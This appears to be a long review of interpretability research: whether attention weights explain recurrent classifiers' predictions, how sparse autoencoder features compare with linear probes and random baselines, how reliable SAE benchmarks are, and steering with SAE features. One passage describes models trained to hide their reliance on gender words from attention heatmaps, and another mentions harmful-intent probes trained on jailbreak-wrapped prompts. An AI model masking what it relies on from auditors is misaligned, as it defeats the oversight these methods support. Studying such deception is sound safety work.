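"Attention is not not Explanation" dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups because attention made almost no difference there, but kept SST as borderline. This was a close call, since attention adds 0.009 to the score on SST and 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups, and the paper set no threshold. The exclusion still seems reasonable. It also removes the hockey-or-baseball task from 20 Newsgroups, where attention had agreed least with the other measures.

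The next test measured how much attention weights varied across eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those patients is less impressive than it looked.

In the diagnostic test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the BiLSTM's attention weights and used them in a simple network that sees each word in isolation. The network did better with these weights than with uniform ones or ones it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's attention weights evidently contain useful information about which words matter for the task. But the test doesn't show which words the BiLSTM relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the result as a model-independent measure of word importance, whereas a faithful explanation has to be about one particular model.

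Finally, they trained a complete adversarial model. For each text, it minimizes

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where a is the adversary, b is the original model, and TVD is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no task is simply the difference between the two predicted probabilities. A larger λ pushes the attention weights further apart. Adversaries with an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 matched the original models' F1 almost exactly. Very different attention can therefore come from a properly trained model, though at a given divergence its predictions stray further from the original's than in the text-by-text search, which had exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated.

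Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that the adversary's weights were poor guides for the simple network on three of the four tasks. However, they ran that test with λ = 0.001, a stronger setting than those used for the adversary's F1 scores in the table. On diabetes, the adversary trained at this setting had an F1 of only 0.690, lower than a model with uniform attention, so its weights may be poor guides partly because it was a worse model. This doesn't explain the result on IMDB, where the adversary's F1 was still 0.905 at the same setting.

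### Removing weights and hiding words

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some of a trained model's attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. This test avoids the question of alternative weights. In their main models, which weight whole sentences, zeroing the highest weight usually had a larger effect than zeroing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of documents, neither changed the predicted class.

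They then removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and did the same in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words or sentences), the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient, which by definition measures how the decision responds to small changes in a weight. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) supports the same diagnosis. After its training method made an LSTM's hidden states less alike, removing items by attention changed decisions much sooner.

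Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide which words they use. They added a penalty to the training objective,

$$R = -\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\Big)$$

where I is a set of forbidden words. In one task, a BiLSTM had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data arranged so that gender was a useful clue. It was right 96.4% of the time and put 50.3% of its attention on gender words. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 96.4% while attention to those words fell to 0.08%. A BiLSTM that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalized model must still have been using them. Three people who looked at the ordinary heatmaps thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When they looked at the manipulated ones, they thought it had influenced none.

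The models still used the forbidden words, despite giving them little attention, in at least two ways. In the BiLSTM, the information moved into neighbouring hidden states. This couldn't happen in a simpler model without an encoder, so the forbidden words' vectors grew larger instead, which can keep α_t s_t large when α_t is tiny. The manipulation also worked on BERT, a transformer like current language models. Since these are complete trained models, Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to the text-by-text search does not apply. The result shows that an auditor cannot rely on attention without knowing how a model was trained, but it does not show that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

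### Whether an explanation must be the only one

Jain and Wallace treat any other attention weights that give the same prediction as a rival explanation. If the prediction is the same whether all the emphasis falls on "waste" or on "was", they argue, the two words cannot both be responsible for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

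Suppose a model without an encoder processes a review in which "awful" and "dreadful" both have s_t = −5. Swapping their weights doesn't change the prediction, so the weights fail the uniqueness requirement. Yet the weights and the values s_t together describe exactly how the model reached its prediction, so someone who only wants to know that has no reason to require uniqueness. Uniqueness does matter to someone who wants to know which word the prediction depended on, because the model could have given either word zero weight and made the same prediction.

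Both sides accept that the other's question makes sense. Jain and Wallace would like a model to highlight every plausible reason, but grant that a sufficient one may be acceptable. Wiegreffe and Pinter consider uniqueness a well-defined requirement for anyone who wants a full account of how inputs lead to outputs, and say that their own adversarial models should concern such a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, likewise trace the dispute to different assumptions about what makes an explanation faithful. They also warn against refuting explanations by counterexample, because every explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. They would rather measure how faithful a method is on particular models and tasks.

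The disagreement is therefore about the estimand, and the conclusion depends on which one is chosen. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tested whether the hidden states with the most attention carry the most information about the output. For a BiLSTM with the same kind of attention as in the 2019 experiments, the rankings by attention and by information had an average correlation of 0.92. The correlation fell by at most 0.09 in adversarial models trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. The existence of these models counts against attention if explanations must be unique, but it hardly changes how closely attention tracks information. However, the measure pools many texts, so it cannot show whether the heatmap for any one prediction is reliable.

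| Question about the weights | Study | Answer for recurrent classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Could other weights, chosen text by text, give the same prediction? | Jain and Wallace | Usually |
| Could another trained model predict the same with very different weights? | Wiegreffe and Pinter | Yes, on the four tasks tested |
| Do the weights help a simpler model do the task? | Wiegreffe and Pinter | Yes |
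| Does removing the top-weighted items change the decision soonest? | Serrano and Smith | Often not, if the model has an encoder |
| Does a low weight mean that the model barely uses a word? | Pruthi and colleagues | Not if training penalized attention to it |
| Do highly weighted hidden states carry the most information? | Wen and colleagues | Mostly, for this kind of attention |

A multiverse analysis could make each of these answers more precise by varying the dataset, the encoder and the permitted change in the prediction, but researchers would still have to choose which question to ask. The same problem affects circuits, because several circuits can account for one behaviour, and written reasoning, because researchers judge it by competing definitions of faithfulness.

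One remedy is to include the permitted changes in the definition of a faithful explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance, and requires that the model's training covered those interventions. By this standard, the text-by-text search was not a valid test, because the classifiers had never trained with such attention weights.

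### Later work on transformers

Transformers apply attention many times in many layers, so no single set of weights is the obvious explanation. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, surveyed the debate and found that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the task. In BERT and GPT-2, for instance, attention follows grammatical structure fairly well, but this describes the model in general and does not explain a particular decision. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the explanations that several methods give for a one-layer transformer and concluded that gradients and perturbing the input reveal more than attention weights do. Some researchers still use the weights in the way Wiegreffe and Pinter defended. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025)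 presents them as one explanation among several and tests them by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking whether the prediction changes.

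## Sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes and random baselines

Researchers who argue about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are mostly asking the same question, unlike those in the dispute over attention weights. They want to know whether SAE features help find concepts in a model's activations. The answer depends on the baseline. SAE features usually perform worse than an ordinary linear probe, and whether they outperform a random SAE depends on how random that SAE is.

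### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues trained their probes on the activations of the chat version of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The out-of-distribution test prompts came from other sources and included some that look toxic but are harmless.

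The training and test data included disguised prompts to make the task harder. Harmful requests had jailbreaks added to them. Innocent requests, such as a request to count the words in a passage, contained dangerous-looking text, but their correct label was "harmless". Four jailbreaks and two innocent requests appeared in training, and two more of each appeared only in the out-of-distribution test.

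The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on the single best SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about twenty features could fit it, but they did worse than the linear probe out of distribution. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half of that gap.

A baseline score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, so this task could only show that SAE probes were worse or about as good. Smith and colleagues would have counted a close result as a success, but they set no margin for "close". They describe the remaining gap as small in one place and the performance as distinctly worse in another.

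They varied many of the choices themselves:

| Choice | Options they tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Where to read the activations | Highest value over all tokens, or one fixed token near the end of the user's prompt | Little difference |
| Number of SAE features | 1, or 2 to 50 | More features helped, but a gap remained out of distribution |
| How to select the features | Largest average difference between the classes, or a regression that drops weak features | Similar results |
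| SAE training data | Ordinary text, chats only, or ordinary text followed by chats | Chats helped, whether used alone or for fine-tuning |
| Details of fine-tuning | Different starting points, resetting some of the features, adding the probes' own training prompts | No clear difference |
| Input to the linear probe | Raw activations, or the SAE's reconstruction of them | The score out of distribution fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one |

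Most of these variations gave the SAE another chance to outperform the linear probe, but all of them concern one concept in one model. The last row suggests that the SAE did worse partly because it discards some information that the probe uses.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that one of their choices favoured the linear probe. When they inspected the SAE features that best separated the two training sources, they found one that responded to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. They cleaned up such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have relied on them and generalized worse, although the SAE probes could have relied on them too. The final scores therefore do not reflect the SAE's role in improving the linear probe's training data. Smith and colleagues do not report a run on the uncleaned data, which would show how much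 this mattered.

They also came to doubt the reasoning behind the test. Even a perfect SAE would have features for accidental patterns like question marks as well as for danger, and nothing in particular would make a sparse probe select the danger features. If that is right, the linear probe's better performance is weaker evidence against SAEs than they first thought.

### The same comparison on 113 datasets

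In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

Their main test imitates a practitioner who trains several kinds of probe, keeps the one with the best score on validation data, and applies it to new data. The practitioner starts with a set B of five standard methods, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues then add a set S of SAE probes and measure how much the final score improves:

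$$\Delta = A_{\text{test}}\Big(\arg\max_{p\,\in\, B\cup S} A_{\text{val}}(p)\Big) - A_{\text{test}}\Big(\arg\max_{p\,\in\, B} A_{\text{val}}(p)\Big)$$

Here A is the AUROC of probe p on the validation or test data. Choosing the probe on validation data is important. Suppose ten SAE probes and the baseline all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and chance shifts each test score independently by about 0.01. The best of the ten SAE probes will then score about 0.915 on average, so choosing it by its test score will make it look better than the baseline when it isn't.

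With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this and were more interested in harder conditions. SAE features are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain information that the activations lack. With unlimited data, a flexible enough probe on the activations would do at least as well as any SAE probe. SAE features could help only by making the right pattern easier to find when examples are few or misleading.

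| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best choice with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best choice with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful gain |
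| Changed test prompts | Eight datasets, for example translated into another language | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Often worse |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so a practitioner could not have used the validation data to choose a method. These conditions therefore needed a direct comparison.

A single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the test prompts were translated into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The SAE had therefore learned something narrower than the concept.

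Kantamneni and colleagues made some choices that favoured the baselines. They used the layer on which the baselines did best, and they tried five methods on the raw activations but only logistic regression on the SAE features. They also favoured the SAEs by choosing their sparsity based on average test score. They compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight but not statistically significant improvement over time. Of the negative results about SAEs discussed here, theirs comes closest to a multiverse analysis, and the conclusion held in all four conditions.

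### Advantages that stronger baselines removed

Some results did favour SAEs at first. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes when they took each feature's highest value over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still saw only the last token. They therefore gave it a way to use the whole prompt as well, by training a probe that weights the tokens with attention:

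$$\text{score} = \sum_t \operatorname{softmax}_t(x_t\cdot q)\,(x_t\cdot v)$$

where x_t is the activation at token t, q determines how much each token counts, and v reads the concept from it. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper gives the number of datasets as 60. If so, the apparent advantage and its disappearance both rest on a handful of datasets.

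SAEs also seemed good at exposing flawed data. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one feature that responded mostly to full stops separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because AI texts more often ended with a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw.

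CoLA is a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. An SAE feature helped reveal many ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. Logistic regression also revealed such sentences. When three language models relabelled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority label differed from the original for 25% of them.

On the quarter of sentences that were mislabelled, the single feature agreed with the new verdicts more often than logistic regression did, and this advantage survived. It is less impressive because both methods were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the rest. To be right about a mislabelled sentence, a classifier has to contradict the kind of label it was trained on, and a single feature with one threshold is probably less able than logistic regression to reproduce labelling errors.

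Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point, not a case against SAEs in general, and admit that more work on the SAE probes might have made them competitive. Another team had reported that SAE probes did better on safety-related data after several modifications, but only when compared with probes that read a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues partly checked this by trying one of the modifications, which turns each feature into a yes-or-no value, and found that it did not help significantly.

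### Random parts inside the SAE

Random baselines address a more basic question than linear probes do, which is whether training the SAE achieved anything that the usual scores can detect. An SAE turns an activation x into feature values z and then rebuilds x from them:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step, the encoder, determines which features are active. In the second, the decoder, each active feature contributes its own direction d_j.

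Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one part held at or near its random starting values. In one version they froze the decoder directions, and in another the encoder weights. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The table shows the scores they give for particular SAE designs and sparsity levels:

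| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (RAVEL) | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

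In automated interpretability, one language model describes a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. This is mostly true of the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But if a direction starts at u, and a useful direction v is at right angles to u, the constraint allows training to move the first direction to 0.8u + 0.6v, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v. Training can therefore change each direction a lot, and it can change the encoder freely. The fully trained SAE does clearly better than the stricter baselines on explained variance and on RAVEL.

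*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps explain why a frozen decoder does so well at detecting concepts. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, which makes its reconstructions useless, and the scores for concept detection and automated interpretability stayed the same. These scores depend only on the encoder, so they can't be used to tell whether a decoder is random. The RAVEL score, which does use the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

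Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights throughout, adjusted to have as many active features as the trained one. It did worse on all six benchmarks. The random SAE scored 0.744 against the trained SAE's 0.858 on one concept-detection benchmark, 0.694 against 0.790 on automated interpretability, and 0.291 against 0.697 on RAVEL. On one of the other three, the gap was small compared with the noise. This partly answers Korznikov and colleagues, because the benchmarks can be used to tell a trained SAE from a completely random one. But 0.744 is surprisingly high for random features, and someone who expected chance to be 0.5 could easily mistake it for partial success.

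Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The experiment shows convincingly that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. But it is a poor guide to how often real SAEs fail, partly because the result depends heavily on the SAE design and random directions overlap far more in 100 dimensions than in 2,304.

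Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead and trained ordinary SAEs on its activations. This is closer to the weight test for saliency maps. They used open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, features from random models were about as easy to describe automatically as those from trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that automated interpretability scores differed between trained and random one-layer models.

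A model with random weights still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can learn a feature that responds only to "rabbit", and such a feature is very easy to describe. As a control, Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving the model a new random vector each time a word occurred, and the interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

They also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. If p_w is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word w, the entropy is

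$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single word and 3 for one that responds equally to eight words. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not show the same rise. So at least one simple measure detects what the models learned, even where the interpretability score does not.

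The SAE may still have worked here, because a random model may contain only features for single words. The result shows only that a high average interpretability score is not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs capture more from trained models. Their paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but they changed the title to a claim about the metrics.

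Little has been published in reply. A comment in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the particular pipeline used to write and score the descriptions. This explanation is plausible because Heap and colleagues mainly used one language model for both tasks, and they suggest trying others.

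### Whether the scores can carry a verdict

Many of these comparisons use metrics from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin audited six of its benchmarks, starting with the noise that comes from the evaluation alone. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated the standard deviation s of each metric. If someone then scores two SAEs once each, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about s√2, so the smallest reliable difference at the 5% level is

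$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.776 \times 1.414\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

The multiplier 2.776 comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, because s is estimated from five runs. If s were known exactly, the multiplier would be 1.96 and the threshold would be 2.77s.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
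| Concept detection on 113 tasks, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Concept detection on five datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), ten features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), fifty features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.27s for three evaluations and 1.46s for five, not the 1.6s and 1.0s that the paper states. These thresholds are for comparing two particular SAEs. Showing that one way of training SAEs is better than another requires a larger difference, because results also vary between training runs.

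The formula helps to interpret the headline comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs scored 0.72 and a frozen baseline 0.69 at detecting concepts from one feature. A gap of 0.03 would be within the noise if each had been evaluated only once, but they repeated the comparison with three seeds, which lowers the threshold to about 0.02 before any allowance for differences in training. The trained SAE was therefore probably a little better, and the claim that the baseline "matches" it is true only if one regards 0.03 as negligible.

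SCR and TPP are noisy, but their more serious problem is that they can give better SAEs lower scores. SCR removes the features linked to a misleading clue, such as gender, and measures how much less a biased classifier depends on it. TPP removes the features linked to one class and measures whether only that class's classifier loses accuracy. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. At the usual setting of ten features, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. On artificial data, an SAE that Chanin built to be perfect had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics, and the evidence supports this.

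To test whether the metrics can be used to choose between similar SAEs, Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. On nine metric settings, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. If a metric contained no information about the variants, the three winners would all differ 37.5% of the time (4 × 3 × 2 out of 64 combinations), so noise alone would often produce this result. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants more clearly than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The variants may also have been almost equally good, leaving little to detect.

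The audit mainly weakens claims that one SAE is better than another, or that a partly random SAE is just as good. It weakens the comparison with linear probes much less. That comparison scores probes on how well they classify labelled examples, and the most reliable benchmark Chanin found was adapted from the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

An SAE can also score well without having found a stable set of features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Several SAEBench scores barely changed. But for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, closely matched a feature of the 500-million-token SAE.

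### Discovering concepts nobody named in advance

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, try to reconcile the negative results with continued enthusiasm for SAEs. They observe that SAEs failed on tasks where the researcher names a concept beforehand and then detects it, or steers towards it as in the benchmark AxBench. They argue that SAEs do better when the researcher is trying to find an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline, without starting from a particular hypothesis.

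One of their two main examples is a method for generating hypotheses, from a study led by Movva, who also co-wrote the position paper. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selects the features that predict an outcome such as clicks, and asks a language model to describe them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including topic models and simply prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The other example is Anthropic's work on how a model plans a rhyme. A feature for "rabbit" was active after the first line of a couplet, although the word came only at the end of the second line. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model, but Peng and colleagues describe no comparison with a rival method.

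There is a good argument that unreliable features do less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, but it misses half of those headlines. It would be a poor detector, but it is good enough as a source of ideas, because the researcher can now label every headline directly for whether it is about protests and test the hypothesis on those labels, without using the SAE again.

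This check catches false discoveries, but no test of the listed concepts can reveal concepts the SAE missed. An auditor looking for unknown dangerous behaviour needs to know about those too. The artificial-data experiments by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. The low match rates that Ghosh and colleagues found also mean that another SAE might have produced a different list.

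The results of Kantamneni and colleagues are also a partial counterexample. They used an SAE to discover two flaws, one involving full stops and the other labelling errors, without specifying either in advance. Logistic regression could reveal the same flaws, but they tried it only afterwards, when they already knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues, who made a similar discovery with the question marks, were not sure that they would ever have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that a linear probe reveals only its single strongest pattern, while an SAE separates several.

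The argument therefore narrows the negative claim without overturning it. Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues showed that SAE features rarely beat a good probe at detecting a concept that is already named and labelled. Peng and colleagues accept this but distinguish detecting known concepts from discovering new ones. They drew this distinction after the results came out, so it was easy to fit to them, but it predicts that SAEs will beat even strong baselines on new discovery tasks. A fair test would give two groups the same flawed dataset and time limit, provide an SAE to only one group, and count the flaws each group finds.

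## Steering a model with sparse autoencoder features

A feature that detects a concept poorly might still help produce it, so the fact that linear probes beat SAE probes doesn't settle whether SAEs are useful for steering. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and found that SAEs did worse than even simple baselines. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) later reported SAE scores about three times as high and attributed the earlier result to a poor choice of features. The paper's own figures show that better features account for only part of the improvement.

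### Amplifying one feature

To steer towards the concept of an SAE feature j, a researcher adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction d_j to the activation x at one layer and lets the rest of the model run as usual:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

Here m_j is a reference size, such as the feature's highest activation, and α is the steering strength. Steering has no effect if α is too small and makes the model repeat itself if α is too large. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an article on tuning SAE steering, reports that steering works best when the added vector is about half the typical size of the layer's activations, and that the workable range around this size is narrow.

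AxBench gives the steered model an ordinary instruction, and a second language model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contains the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The score is the harmonic mean

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

which is 0 if any rating is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, print some examples. With a "China" feature amplified, a model that was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, described Beijing. It got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0. With an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking, which scored 1.5.

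The table gives the scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with about 500 concepts per layer. Arad and colleagues copied the first six rows from AxBench and measured the last two themselves.

| Method | How it introduces the concept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes a prompt asking for it | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | A trained edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
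| LoRA | Fine-tuning through a few added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained both to detect and to produce it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, AxBench | The feature labelled with the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | The same | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, filtered | The same, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

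### Input features and output features

People usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Arad and colleagues argue that this shows what the feature responds to, which may differ from what it makes the model write. To find what it makes the model write, they multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, a technique called the logit lens, and take the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list.

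For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") with the feature strongly amplified. If ℓ* is the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, r its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\Big)\,p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

The rank hardly affects the score in practice, because a token with a probability of 0.1 can have at most nine others above it in a vocabulary of many thousands. An output score of 0.1 therefore means that one of the feature's own tokens has roughly a 10% chance of coming next.

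One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if it had just read "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored high on both. Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third.

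AxBench gives some support to this distinction. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing, for each concept, the feature that best detected it in labelled examples, and the scores barely changed (0.186 and 0.143).

Arad and colleagues first counted how often the steered text contained the feature's 20 tokens, and found that features with high output scores steered better by this measure. The test is partly circular because the output score is computed from the same tokens. AxBench is a better test because its judge isn't given those tokens.

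### Where the improvement came from

At layer 20, the SAE score rose by 0.355, from 0.191 to 0.546. The filter contributed 0.253 of this increase (71%), and the other 0.102 was already present when Arad and colleagues steered with every feature. At layer 31, the filter contributed only 0.083 of a 0.330 increase (25%). Lowering the minimum output score from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the filter's share at layer 20 to 31%. This split also assumes that the filter would have added as much in AxBench's original setup, because Arad and colleagues applied it only in their own.

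It makes sense that the filter matters more at layer 20, about halfway through the network, where few features have much effect on the output. Layer 31, about three-quarters of the way through, has fewer bad features to remove.

Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions, or because language-model judges are unstable. Their appendix shows other differences. Their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas AxBench used an OpenAI model. They drew instructions from separate collections for text, mathematics and code, while Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using a single general collection. They chose the steering strength using a count of the feature's tokens divided by a measure of incoherence, rather than the judge's ratings. If anything, this choice should have lowered their scores.

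Arad and colleagues also averaged in a different order. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers, but they averaged each rating over five answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer mentions the concept and ignores the instruction (C = 2, I = 0, F = 2) and another does the reverse (C = 0, I = 2, F = 2). In AxBench's order, both answers score 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives C = 1, I = 1 and F = 2, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it raises the score most when a method's answers fail in different ways, which is likely when steering is too weak for some instructions and too strong for others.

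It's unclear how much each difference contributed. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 randomly chosen features under their usual labels, keeping AxBench's order of averaging and an OpenAI judge. They got roughly AxBench's result, although they sampled their own instructions and tuned the strength for each feature, so the judge or the averaging is the more likely cause. Someone could test the averaging without running any model, by recomputing the scores from the saved ratings.

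The rival methods' scores were taken directly from AxBench, so those methods were not tested in the new setup. At layer 31, ReFT-r1 would need to gain only 0.069 to match the filtered SAEs, while unfiltered SAEs gained 0.247 from the new setup. The filtered SAEs' lead over DiffMean is more secure. If DiffMean had gained as much as the unfiltered SAEs did, it would have scored 0.424 at layer 20 and 0.405 at layer 31, still below the filtered SAEs.

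### What the filter leaves out

AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so removing the feature removes the concept from the SAE's average. Arad and colleagues do not report how many pairs passed each threshold, but their scores set a limit. Scores cannot be negative, so the pairs that passed cannot have contributed more than the whole set did:

$$\text{share kept} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average over all pairs}}{\text{average over kept pairs}}$$

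| Minimum output score | Score, layer 20 | Most pairs that can remain | Score, layer 31 | Most pairs that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 90% | 0.401 | 97% |
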